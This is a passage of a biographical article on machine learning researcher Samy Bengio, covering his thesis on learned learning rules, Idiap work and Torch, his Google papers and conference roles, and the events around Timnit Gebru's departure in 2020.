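# Samy Bengio's career in machine learning, from Idiap and Torch to Google Brain and Apple

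## What did Samy Bengio do before Google, and what was his part in Torch?

Samy Bengio (born 1965) is a Canadian computer scientist who works on machine learning, in which programs improve by training on examples. He has directed research at Apple since 2021. Before that he spent fourteen years at Google, where he headed part of the deep learning team Google Brain. He came to Google after about eight years at Idiap, a research institute in Martigny, Switzerland, with ties to the university EPFL. At Idiap he co-wrote Torch, an open-source library of machine learning methods and an ancestor of PyTorch, which much of the field now uses to build and train models.

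### A learning rule that is itself learned

Bengio took all three of his degrees in computer science at Université de Montréal. He completed a B.Sc. in 1986, an M.Sc. in 1989 and a doctorate in 1993. His master's thesis was on combining traditional tutoring software with "intelligent" tutoring systems, and he worked on neural networks for his doctorate.

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came along, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Training sets the weights from examples. The usual method is gradient descent: work out how the error would change if each weight moved a little, move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. In a network with several layers, an algorithm known as backpropagation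 does the working out, starting from the error at the output and going back layer by layer. For the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, it changes the weight by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \; o_j \; f'(net_i) \; \varepsilon_i$$

where $o_j$ is the output of the sending unit, $net_i$ is the summed input of the receiving unit, $f'$ is the slope of the activation function at that point, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error at the receiving unit. The constant $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

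People derived that formula with calculus. Bengio's thesis, *Optimisation d'une règle d'apprentissage pour réseaux de neurones artificiels*, treats the formula as one more thing to optimise. The first step is to write the change in weight as a general function with adjustable parameters $\theta$:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = F(\text{quantities available at the connection};\ \theta)$$

Any choice of $\theta$ is then a complete learning rule. Its score is the error that remains after some untrained networks are trained with that rule on a set of tasks. This training is the inner loop, which changes the networks' weights. An outer loop adjusts $\theta$, and so the rule itself, to reduce the remaining error, and then the inner loop runs again.

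Bengio developed this idea with his brother Yoshua, also a computer scientist and later a winner of the Turing Award. Their paper *Learning a synaptic learning rule* presents it partly as a tool for neuroscience. They wanted a rule that could plausibly operate in a brain and still let networks learn difficult tasks, so $F$ takes only local inputs and many neurons share it. Knowledge of biology can narrow the search further by ruling out some forms of $F$ or some network layouts in advance. For the outer loop, the paper concentrates on gradient descent, this time on $\theta$, and on the genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate settings and breeds new ones from those that score best.

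A learning rule tuned on a handful of tasks might work only on those tasks. This is a version of the standard problem of generalisation, which is how well a trained model does on examples it was not trained on, but here each example is a whole learning task. In *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs*, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1995) studied theoretically how well rules estimated on one set of tasks work on another, and reported that their experiments supported the theory.

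The most striking result came a year earlier. Up to then the researchers had to fix the form of $F$ and the number of its parameters before the search began. In *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule* (1994), the same three authors let the search build the formula too. Genetic programming breeds expressions in place of lists of numbers: it recombines pieces of the formulas that score well. On classification tasks it found better rules than the earlier methods had, and the best of them outperformed backpropagation on the given set of tasks. A note by W. Langdon in the bibliography entry for the paper describes the winner as similar to backpropagation, but with the derivative cubed. Taken at its word, that means

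$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \; o_j \; [f'(net_i)]^3 \; \varepsilon_i$$

A sigmoid unit's output $o$ runs smoothly from 0 to 1, and its slope is $o(1-o)$. The slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 and 0.09 at an output of 0.9. For the same error and input, backpropagation therefore changes the weights of a unit at 0.5 about 2.8 times as much as those of a unit at 0.9. The evolved rule cubes the slope, which raises the ratio to about 21 and concentrates the weight changes in units whose outputs are not yet close to 0 or 1.

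Amr Radi and Riccardo Poli of the University of Birmingham, who extended the method some years later, were not very impressed by the result. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks*, they pointed out that the search had only the ingredients of backpropagation to work with (the sending unit's output, the error and the derivative), so it was almost bound to find a similar rule. They added that the new rule shared backpropagation's weaknesses and had been tested only on a very specific problem. Radi and Poli had a reason to stress the limits of the earlier work, since they were presenting their own extension, but the criticism looks fair, and the 1994 abstract restricts its claim to the tasks tried. The rule did not replace backpropagation, which Bengio's own later software used to train its networks. But the general idea, which researchers now call meta-learning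 or learning to learn, has lasted better, and those who search automatically for models of how synapses change still cite the Bengio papers as early examples.

The brothers gave their first interview together in 2019, on the journalist Craig S. Smith's podcast *Eye on A.I.* Smith (2019) introduced them as well known in machine learning, but thought few people knew "how intertwined their professional lives have been". The papers from Montréal support his description of their careers as intertwined, at least for the first half of the 1990s.

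There is little information about the next few years. The 1994 and 1995 papers continue the thesis work, and Bengio's employers before Idiap include Microcell Labs, but the biography on EPFL's *Samy Bengio* page has nothing between the doctorate and Idiap.

### Idiap: voices, faces and support vector machines

In 1999 Bengio moved to Switzerland. According to Idiap's *Former Researchers*, he took over the institute's machine learning group from Eddy Mayoraz that year and headed it for eight years. The institute was strong in speech, and its director, Hervé Bourlard, also ran the speech and audio group. Much of Bengio's work there applied machine learning to recordings of people. Idiap's *Publications of Samy Bengio* has entries for 2001 on speech recognition, on verifying speakers by voice and on a method for handling very large datasets. By 2005 Idiap was also listing papers on recognising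 events in recorded meetings.

Identity verification shows best what the group did. A person claims to be someone, and the system accepts or rejects the claim from a voice sample, a picture of the face, or both. It can fail by accepting an impostor or by rejecting the real client. The Idiap researchers scored systems by the average of those two error rates, the half total error rate:

$$\text{HTER} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{false acceptance rate} + \text{false rejection rate})$$

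The main tool for voices was the Gaussian mixture model, which represents the distribution of a set of measurements as a sum of bell curves. The system has one such model of the client and another of speakers in general (the "world model"). It divides the new recording's likelihood under the client model by its likelihood under the world model, and accepts the claim if the ratio passes a threshold.

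*Speech & Face Based Biometric Authentication at IDIAP* (Sanderson, Bengio and colleagues, 2003) summarises the group's results. In one project, Bengio and Johnny Mariéthoz replaced the fixed threshold with a decision function that a support vector machine (SVM) learned from the two likelihoods. Over more than 36,000 tests, the error fell from 5.55% to 4.73%.

An SVM separates two classes of examples with a boundary, and places it so that the nearest examples on either side are as far away from it as possible. Suppose each example $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Training looks for a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that minimise

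$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

A small $\lVert w \rVert$ means a wide gap between the classes. The terms $\xi_i$ allow some examples to fall inside the gap or on the wrong side, and $C$ sets the penalty for this. Only examples at the edge of the gap, inside it, or on the wrong side affect the boundary, and these are called support vectors. To get a curved boundary, one replaces $w \cdot x$ with a weighted sum of similarities between the new example and the support vectors, measured by a function called a kernel.

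A wide gap should help with generalisation, because a new example that differs slightly from the old ones will probably still land on the right side. But training takes a lot of computation, since it compares every example with every other, and 20,000 examples give 400 million comparisons. Ronan Collobert, who did his doctorate at Idiap, wrote a program called SVMTorch that could handle large problems, and he and Bengio published the method in 2001 in an article on large-scale regression (predicting a number rather than a class). According to the notes for its second version, SVMTorch was "stupendously faster" than the first on some datasets and equal to it on others. The source code was free for academic use, but modifying or redistributing it required permission.

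SVMs also helped to combine evidence from different systems. On XM2VTS, a standard database of faces and voices, the face system alone had an error of 3.22% and the voice system 1.91%. An SVM that took both scores as input reduced the error to 0.69%. Bengio and three co-authors then added estimates of how confident each system was, which lowered the error only slightly, to 0.67%. The estimates were more useful for choosing which cases to leave undecided. When the system set aside fewer than 0.64% of cases, for a delay or a human check, the error on the rest fell to 0.45%.

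Neural networks did not always do well in these tests. On larger face images that the system had located automatically, the Gaussian mixture model had an error of 2.35%, against 11.40% for a multilayer perceptron, the classic layered neural network. When speakers could say anything they liked, neither perceptrons nor SVMs verified them as well as the mixture model did. Sanderson and colleagues suspected that the training objective was the problem, because both methods minimised the total number of mistakes, whereas the evaluation gave equal weight to false acceptances and false rejections. Early experiments with a more suitable objective looked promising.

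A group that repeatedly compares quite different methods on the same data has an obvious use for a single program that includes them all.

### Torch

On 25 September 2001, Bengio announced Torch, "yet another machine learning library", written in C++ and free for anyone to use and change under the GPL licence (*Torch*, 2001). He wrote that it "has been written mainly by Ronan Collobert" and named himself and Mariéthoz among the other contributors. He signed the announcement as research director and leader of the machine learning group.

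That first version had SVMs (mostly the SVMTorch code), Gaussian mixtures, hidden Markov models for sequences such as speech, and simple methods such as nearest neighbours. It also had tools for measuring generalisation, such as K-fold cross-validation, in which the user splits the data into K parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest.

The first item in the announcement was "gradient-machines", meaning anything that gradient descent can train. Torch built these out of small modules, with names like Linear, Tanh and SoftMax, that users could plug together as they liked. The design works because a module needs to know nothing about the rest of the network. It has to do two things:

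- In the forward pass, it takes an input and computes an output.
- In the backward pass, it takes the slope of the error with respect to its output, and computes the slope with respect to its input. If it has weights, it computes their slopes as well.

Take a network with one input and one output, made of a Linear module, a Tanh module and another Linear module. To keep it small, each Linear module here multiplies by a single weight and adds nothing. Let the weights be $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 1$, the input $x = 1$ and the desired output $t = 1$. The forward pass runs from left to right:

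$$a = w_1 x = 0.5, \qquad h = \tanh(a) \approx 0.462, \qquad y = w_2 h \approx 0.462$$

With the error defined as $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, its slope at the output is $y - t \approx -0.538$. The backward pass hands this number from module to module in reverse order:

1. The second Linear module finds the slope for its own weight, $-0.538 \times h \approx -0.249$. It passes back $-0.538 \times w_2 = -0.538$.
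2. The Tanh module has no weights. It multiplies what it receives by its own slope, $1 - h^2 \approx 0.786$, and passes back $-0.423$.
3. The first Linear module finds the slope for its weight, $-0.423 \times x = -0.423$.

Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 then subtracts a tenth of each slope from its weight, giving $w_1 \approx 0.542$ and $w_2 \approx 1.025$. With these weights, the same input gives an output of about 0.507, a little closer to 1.

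The same procedure works for any number and combination of modules. A user who invents a new kind of layer writes its two passes and can then use it in any network. Real networks use vectors and matrices instead of single numbers, but the steps are the same. By 2003, according to Sanderson and colleagues, a few lines of C++ were enough to set up a multilayer perceptron or even a complex convolutional network, a type suited to images. They hoped that a common framework would make methods easier to invent and compare, and the verification experiments at Idiap used it that way.

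Users were asked to cite an Idiap research report by Collobert, Bengio and Mariéthoz, *Torch: A Modular Machine Learning Software Library* (2002). The modular idea predated Torch. The credits of a later version, Torch5, acknowledge that the gradient machines were strongly inspired by SN, an earlier library by Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun that later became Lush.

### From Torch to PyTorch

The credits stay consistent from one version to the next. The documentation for version 2 of Torch gives Collobert as author, with Bengio and Mariéthoz as main contributors, and places the development at both Idiap and Université de Montréal. On the home page of the next version, Torch3's *What's Torch?*, Collobert is "The Guru", Mariéthoz "Capt'ain Debug" and Bengio "Distributions Wizard". The joke title fits the later record of who wrote what: "distributions" was Torch's name for the part with the Gaussian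 mixtures and hidden Markov models, which were also the standard tools of Idiap's speech work. Torch3 reached release 3.1 in August 2004, still in C++, and now under the more permissive BSD licence. (When Bengio posted it to a directory of open-source software in November 2007, his entry, *Project details for Torch*, still gave the licence as GPL.)

Torch5 was a larger break because its developers kept C for the heavy computation but put a scripting language, Lua, on top, so that users could experiment without writing C++. The project began in November 2006, and a stable version followed in June 2007, the year Bengio left for Google. Torch5's *What's Torch?* calls it the official successor of Torch3, developed at NEC Laboratories America and Google Labs. According to the credits page, Collobert designed the system and wrote the core and the neural network package, to which Jason Weston added.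 Bengio wrote the packages for distributions, non-parametric methods such as nearest neighbours, and speech.

Bengio did not co-author *Torch7* (Collobert, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2011), which presented the next version. That version still combined Lua with fast low-level code, and it added routines for graphics processors, the chips on which most neural networks now train. *Implementing Neural Networks Efficiently* (2012) explains the combination as a compromise between the flexibility of Lua and the speed of compiled code.

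PyTorch grew out of Torch7 in 2016. Soumith Chintala, who had helped to maintain Torch7 and was then at Facebook's AI laboratory, recounts in *PyTorch's design origins* (2023) that the team started from a copy of the Torch7 code. They wanted its low-level C code for linear algebra and neural networks, which a group of contributors had already separated from Lua. They also wanted to be able to load models that people had saved in Torch7. To load those models, they translated the old neural network package into Python and kept it as a "legacy" module.

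They wrote the new design from scratch, modeling it mainly on torch-autograd, an add-on for Torch7, and Chainer, a Japanese library. The important difference from the old Torch is how PyTorch gets the backward pass. In the old Torch, as in the example above, the user first assembles the modules, and each one comes with a backward pass that somebody has written. PyTorch records the operations of an ordinary Python program as it runs and works out the backward pass from that record. Users can still plug together Linear and Tanh modules, but these now rely on the recorded operations for their backward pass.

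Idiap's *PyTorch becomes part of the Linux Foundation* therefore overstates the connection when it says that PyTorch originated from a paper the institute published in 2002. There is continuity in both the software and the people. Collobert worked on it from SVMTorch to Torch7, and the practice of building networks from modules continued throughout, having already been used in SN. But Chintala's account begins with Torch7, and the code it describes PyTorch taking over is numerical and neural network code, which does not include the distributions, non-parametric and speech packages that carry Bengio's name. EPFL's biography says only that he "co-wrote" Torch, which the credits support, though Collobert wrote most of it.

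## What did he research at Google, and what did he do for the field's conferences?

Bengio moved to Google in 2007 and continued his work from Idiap on matching images to text queries. One result was WSABIE ("Web Scale Annotation by Image Embedding", pronounced "wasabi"), a method for the closely related task of choosing text labels for an image. In *WSABIE*, Weston, Bengio and Usunier (2011) placed every image and label in one shared space, and trained their positions so that an image's correct label scored above the wrong ones. They used almost 10 million web images and 109,444 possible labels. WSABIE's top-ranked label was correct only 1.03% of the time, but this was about twice the best competing method's 0.52%, and WSABIE needed 82 MB of memory where the others needed 8.2 GB or more. The experiments ran on Torch5, which Weston and Bengio had helped to write.

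### His place in Google Brain

Google Brain began in 2011, when Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google and Andrew Ng of Stanford started a project on large neural networks. Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*, from April 2021, describes Bengio as "among its first employees involved" and Dean as a "founding member", more cautiously than some accounts, which call Bengio a co-founder too. His publications are weak evidence for the Reuters version. Among the 81 papers listed in ML Anthology's *Bengio, Samy*, the first with Dean and Corrado dates from 2013, but people can join a project well before they publish with its founders. The record only supports calling him an early member.

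His own biographies differ on his later role at Google. The EPFL one describes him as "heading part of the Google Brain team", while the one on the ICLR conference's website leaves out "part of". The EPFL wording is almost certainly right, because Dean and others led Brain as a whole. Bengio's part included the Ethical AI team until February 2021.

Three papers Bengio co-wrote in these years became especially well known. He is not the first author of any of them, and in machine learning the first author normally led the work.

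### Captions for images

Oriol Vinyals led the earliest of the three, *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014), which appeared at a computer vision conference in 2015. Earlier programs for describing pictures mostly detected objects and put their names into sentence templates, or picked the best fit from a stock of existing captions. *Show and Tell* borrowed a method from machine translation. Translation systems had begun to use one neural network to turn a sentence into a list of numbers and a second to turn those numbers into a sentence in another language. The Google team replaced the first network with one for images.

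The system writes a caption as follows:

1. A convolutional network, which other researchers had already trained to classify images, turns the picture into a list of numbers.
2. These numbers go into a recurrent network, a type that handles a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. (The team used a variety called LSTM, whose memory is easier to train.)
3. The recurrent network gives a probability for every word in its dictionary. The chosen word becomes the next input, and this repeats until the network produces a special stop word.

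Training adjusts the weights to maximise the probability of the captions that people wrote. For an image $I$ and a caption made of words $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_N$, that means maximising

$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_{t=0}^{N} \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

The recurrent network receives the image only once, at the start. The team tried supplying it at every step, but the results got worse because the network fitted noise in the images.

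The main measure was BLEU-1, the percentage of words in the generated caption that also occur in captions written by people. On the Pascal test set, the system scored 59, against 25 for the best earlier system and about 69 for people. Vinyals and colleagues conceded that much of this gain probably came just from having better image features than the older system. On Flickr30k, a set of photographs from Flickr, the score rose from 56 to 66, and people scored 68.

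BLEU is a crude measure, though. Suppose the system writes "a man throwing a frisbee in a park" and a person wrote "a man holds a frisbee in the park". Six of the eight words match, for a score of 75, although the caption gets the action wrong. On BLEU-4, which also counts matching sequences of up to four words, the system even scored higher than people on the large COCO dataset, 27.7 to 21.7. But on Flickr8k, a smaller set of photographs, human raters gave the system's captions an average of 2.37 on a scale from 1 to 4, and captions by people 3.89. The system's best caption was a sentence from the training data 80% of the time.

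In their 2016 follow-up, also called *Show and Tell*, the same four authors report that an improved version of the model tied with Microsoft Research for first place in the 2015 COCO captioning contest. They also released the code. But a successor had appeared within three months of the original paper. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), which Yoshua Bengio co-wrote, let the network focus on different parts of the image as it produced each word.

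### Networks that fit random labels

Chiyuan Zhang, a doctoral student at MIT, led the second paper, on generalisation, while he was an intern at Google Brain. Large neural networks often have many more weights than training examples, so they could in principle memorise the examples and learn nothing useful for new ones. In practice many do well on new examples, and theorists had several explanations for this.

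In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used CIFAR10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They gave every image a random label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled an aeroplane, then trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. A small version of Google's Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, which is no better than guessing. With the true labels, it also reached 100% in training, but got 85.75% of the test images right.

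The networks also fitted images of pure random noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels without being tuned for the task.

The two CIFAR10 runs show why this undercut the usual explanations. The gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, though the network, its size and the training method were the same. A theory based only on those three things must give the same guarantee in both cases. To hold for the random labels, that guarantee must allow a gap of 90 points, which makes it useless for the true labels.

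One such theory uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models $\mathcal{H}$ can match random labels. For $n$ examples $x_i$ and labels $\sigma_i$ that are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, it is

$$R(\mathcal{H}) = \text{average over } \sigma \text{ of } \; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

This measure is how well the best-matching model in the family agrees with random labels, averaged over many draws of the labels. Roughly, the theory guarantees that test error is at most the training error plus this number. But if the networks can match any labels, the number is about 1, and the theory guarantees only that the error will not exceed 100%. The VC dimension, an older measure of how many examples a family can label in every possible way, has the same problem. Uniform stability measures how much the trained model can change when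 one example is replaced by another. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same for both runs.

The remaining possible explanation for why networks generalise was regularisation, the name for techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. When Zhang and colleagues switched these techniques off, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. With two of the techniques switched on, the network still learned 91.18% of the random labels. The one exception was a network called AlexNet, which could not fit random labels on CIFAR10 when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The researchers concluded that regularisation helps networks generalise but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

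They also proved that memorising takes quite a small network. Two layers and $2n+d$ weights are enough to reproduce any labels on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. The proof reduces each example to a single number $x$ and puts the examples in order. Each hidden unit $j$ outputs $\max(x - b_j, 0)$, with its threshold $b_j$ just below the $j$-th example. The first example therefore activates only the first unit, the second example activates the first two, and so on, which makes it possible to find the output weights one at a time. Take three examples at 1, 2 and 3, thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and desired outputs of 1, 0 and 1:

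$$0.5\,w_1 = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; w_1 = 2$$
$$1.5\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; w_2 = -6$$
$$2.5\,w_1 + 1.5\,w_2 + 0.5\,w_3 = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; w_3 = 10$$

For CIFAR10 this construction needs about 102,000 weights. The small Inception network had 1.65 million.

The paper offers no replacement theory, but it does examine one candidate, the idea that gradient descent itself tends to find simple solutions. In linear models, gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the solution with the smallest weights that fits the data. But small weights turned out to be a poor predictor of low test error. On a dataset of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

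In 2021 Zhang and colleagues republished the paper with an extra section and "(Still)" added to the title. The new section describes how others had derived tighter guarantees and studied which solutions gradient descent tends to find. It also discusses "double descent", the finding that as a model grows, its test error can fall, rise because of overfitting, and then fall again once the model is much larger than it needs to be to fit all the training data. The textbook view had included only the first fall and the rise. Zhang and colleagues thought that a full mathematical account "remains challenging".

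Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, called the paper influential and took its lesson to be that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about test performance. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that theorists had known of the gap in their understanding since at least the 1990s, but credits Zhang's team with sharpening the problem and setting off a large research effort, which by then had not produced a satisfactory answer. Bengio later co-wrote several papers on how to predict generalisation.

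### Adversarial examples on paper

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. By 2016 researchers knew how to make such images, but they had nearly always fed the altered file straight into the classifier. A robot or a security camera takes its own pictures, and the alterations might not survive being photographed. Alexey Kurakin of Google Brain led a paper with Goodfellow and Bengio, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), that tested whether they did. It came out at ICLR in 2017.

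The simplest attack they used, the "fast" method, relies on the same backward pass as training, but it leaves the weights alone and changes the image $X$ in the direction that increases the error $J$:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

Only the sign of each slope matters. With $\epsilon = 16$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, a value of 100 becomes 116 if its slope is positive and 84 if it is negative. People see at most a little noise, but hundreds of thousands of small changes all push the classifier in the same direction. The team also used two iterative methods, which take many steps of size 1 and recalculate the slopes each time. One increases the error, and the other moves the image towards the class that the network rates least likely, so the network might label a dog as an aeroplane.

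The team printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the photos automatically and gave them to an Inception classifier. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen images. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with $\epsilon = 16$, and the last column shows the share of successful attacks that printing and photographing undid.

| Attack | Clean image, photographed | Altered image, original file | Altered image, photographed | Attacks undone |
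|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The fast method, the cruder attack, held up best when the images were printed and photographed. The least-likely-class method was very effective on the original files, but it depended on fine patterns of pixels that the printer and camera mostly destroyed. Each experiment used only 102 images, so each accuracy figure could be off by up to about ten points. The gaps of 11 to 13 points between neighbouring methods in the third column could therefore partly be chance, but the gap of almost 24 points between the fast and least-likely-class methods is too large for that. When an attacker could first select images on which the fast method worked with high confidence, accuracy on the photos fell further, to 5.1%.

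In these experiments the attacker knew everything about the classifier, and the photographer held the phone roughly straight in normal indoor light. Kurakin and colleagues relaxed the first condition in a demonstration, in which printed images also fooled a phone app that ran a different model. The second condition drew more criticism. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that standard adversarial examples often fail when the viewpoint shifts, so real systems might not have been at risk from them. But it also presents objects that fooled classifiers from many angles, which shows that changes in viewpoint don't reliably protect a system.

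The claim to be first is also debatable. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition systems with printed glasses frames in the same year, and had submitted their paper to a conference before Kurakin's appeared. Sharif's team optimised the frames to survive printing, while Kurakin's team found that many ordinary adversarial examples survived without such optimisation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, credits both papers with starting the discussion of physical attacks. By 2023 there was enough work on these attacks for a separate survey, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, which has the same title as Kurakin's paper.

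### Running ICLR and NeurIPS

Machine learning researchers publish their main results at conferences, so conference organizers have much of the power that journal editors have in other fields. Bengio was program chair of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, in 2015 and 2016, and sat on its board from 2018 to 2020. He was also program chair of NeurIPS, then called NIPS, in 2017 and its general chair in 2018, and he later joined its board.

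Program chairs set the rules for peer review, recruit the senior reviewers and make the final choice of papers. A general chair is responsible for the whole event, including workshops, tutorials and on-site arrangements. The board governs the foundation that runs the conference and decides long-term matters, such as the conference's name.

In 2017 Bengio was a program co-chair of NIPS with Rob Fergus, S.V.N. Vishwanathan and Hanna Wallach. The conference received 3,240 submissions and accepted 679, or 21%, according to the slides for its *opening remarks* (2017). Of the accepted papers, 40 got a full talk. To cope with the numbers, the chairs added a new layer of 26 senior area chairs above 183 area chairs and 2,093 reviewers. They gave each reviewer at most six papers and allowed at most two reviewers from the same institution on a paper.

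Synced's *NIPS* (2017), a news report on the conference, says Bengio presented these statistics, but it also says accepted papers rose by 90%. That figure cannot be right, because the report has submissions rising by only 30% and, according to the slides, the acceptance rate fell slightly. Accepted papers must therefore have risen by less than 30%.

The chairs also examined whether posting a paper online before review, which can reveal the authors' names, improved its chances. The acceptance rate was 29% for papers already online and 15% for the rest. Among those online, it was 35% if reviewers had seen the paper there and 25% if they had not. Reviewers may have favoured famous names, or better papers may have been more likely to go online and attract attention. The slides give no explanation beyond "many hypotheses consistent with the data".

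### From NIPS to NeurIPS

The short name had prompted sexual jokes for years, and it is also a slur against Japanese people. According to Gizmodo, the issue became pressing around the 2017 meeting, when people held an unofficial pre-conference event called "TITS". In March 2018 professors and students at Johns Hopkins University wrote to the organisers asking for a new name, and in April the organisers began collecting opinions.

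The resulting poll had 2,270 respondents. Packt Hub reports that about 30% supported a change and 31% strongly disagreed with one. Women made up only around 13% of the sample, and 44% of them favoured a change, compared with 28% of men. In October the board announced that it had found no consensus and would keep the name, according to Synced's *Poll Results Released* (2018).

Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and research director at Nvidia, started a petition that had more than 1,200 signatures by the end of the month, according to The Register (2018). Some experts told the same outlet that the poll was unfair because it had gone only to people who had attended before. According to *NIPS Name Debate*, some students were afraid to support a change openly in case their supervisors retaliated. In mid-November, about two weeks before the conference, the board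 gave way and adopted "NeurIPS".

Bengio was general chair that year, but it was the board that refused the change in October and reversed its decision in November. There is no good basis for crediting or blaming him personally for either decision.

The renamed conference met in Montreal, where he had studied. It received 4,854 submissions, 50% more than the year before, and accepted 1,010, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *NeurIPS 2018 conference review*. It also had a new code of conduct and childcare support. On its *Diversity & Inclusion* page, NeurIPS thanks four volunteer advisers for that year, including Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team.

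## Why did he leave Google in 2021?

By 2020 Bengio was managing hundreds of people at Google, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. That figure is imprecise, and a version of Bloomberg's report on his resignation, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021), mentions only "some researchers". Bengio reported to Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, the division of more than 3,000 people that Jeff Dean headed.

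The Ethical AI team had about a dozen members. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the team made up no more than 6% of the people under Bengio, but nearly all the events that led up to his resignation concerned the team.

### The team and its two leaders

Margaret Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images in words, came to Google from Microsoft in 2016 and founded the team the next year. Its members published research on the social harms of AI and advised Google's product teams. They noticed, for example, that Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer, and Google changed the feature to avoid gendered pronouns.

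Bengio helped recruit Timnit Gebru. He and Dean met her in December 2017 at a workshop held by Black in AI, a group she had co-founded, and suggested that she come to Google. Two months later, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published evidence that commercial programs for detecting gender from faces were nearly perfect for white men and highly inaccurate for Black women. Gebru had heard from several women that Google treated women badly, and considered turning the job down. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Mitchell persuaded her by offering to share the leadership of the team. Gebru started in September 2018.

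Both women reported to Bengio and came to see him as an ally. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru said that women made up 14% of Google Research's hires and 39% of Bengio's, though she didn't give the years or numbers. She thought he had probably protected her team from other leaders, and that this got him into trouble too. He also had to pass on their doubts about her. When she was due to become a manager, he told her that leaders above him had asked whether she knew she could lose her job for certain things.

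Gebru gave this interview less than two weeks after losing her job, when she was angry with Bengio's superiors and had reason to be grateful to him. But others at Google Brain also spoke well of him as a manager. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher there, told Reuters that Bengio had "created a space where everyone felt welcome".

Bloomberg reported that Gebru went with some women to meetings with Dean and Bengio, and that she and her colleagues at Google Research took several allegations of harassment and bullying to managers. Google said many of the accounts in Bloomberg's story were inaccurate.

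### Two weeks in November and December 2020

In September 2020 Gebru began writing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper was about large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text from enormous amounts of writing, mostly from the web. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors drew on earlier studies to argue that nobody could properly check so much text, so the models would pick up racist and sexist language and repeat it. They also raised concerns about how much energy training uses.

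The paper had no new experiments, and Mitchell, another co-author, expected people to find it boring. But Google's search engine used BERT, one of the models the paper discussed.

On 19 November, Kacholia told Gebru in a video meeting to withdraw the paper, which she had already submitted to a conference, or to take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru had until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

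Kacholia gave Bengio a document that listed the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not to send it to her. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's memory and her notes from the time, the supposed flaws were that the paper handled its topics "casually" and was too bleak about the technology, but the document contained no specific edits. She told MIT Technology Review that Bengio was "horrified by the whole thing" and thought it was no way to treat researchers.

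Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply, in which she asked how she could revise the paper. On Monday 30 November Kacholia asked her only to confirm that she had withdrawn it or removed the names. On Tuesday Gebru sent two emails:

- She offered Kacholia a deal. She would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for the future. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to make sure that her team was stable.
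- She wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and dismissing its diversity programmes as a waste of time.

Kacholia turned down the deal on Wednesday 2 December. She wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects", and that parts of the email to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru first learned that her employment had ended from a member of her team.

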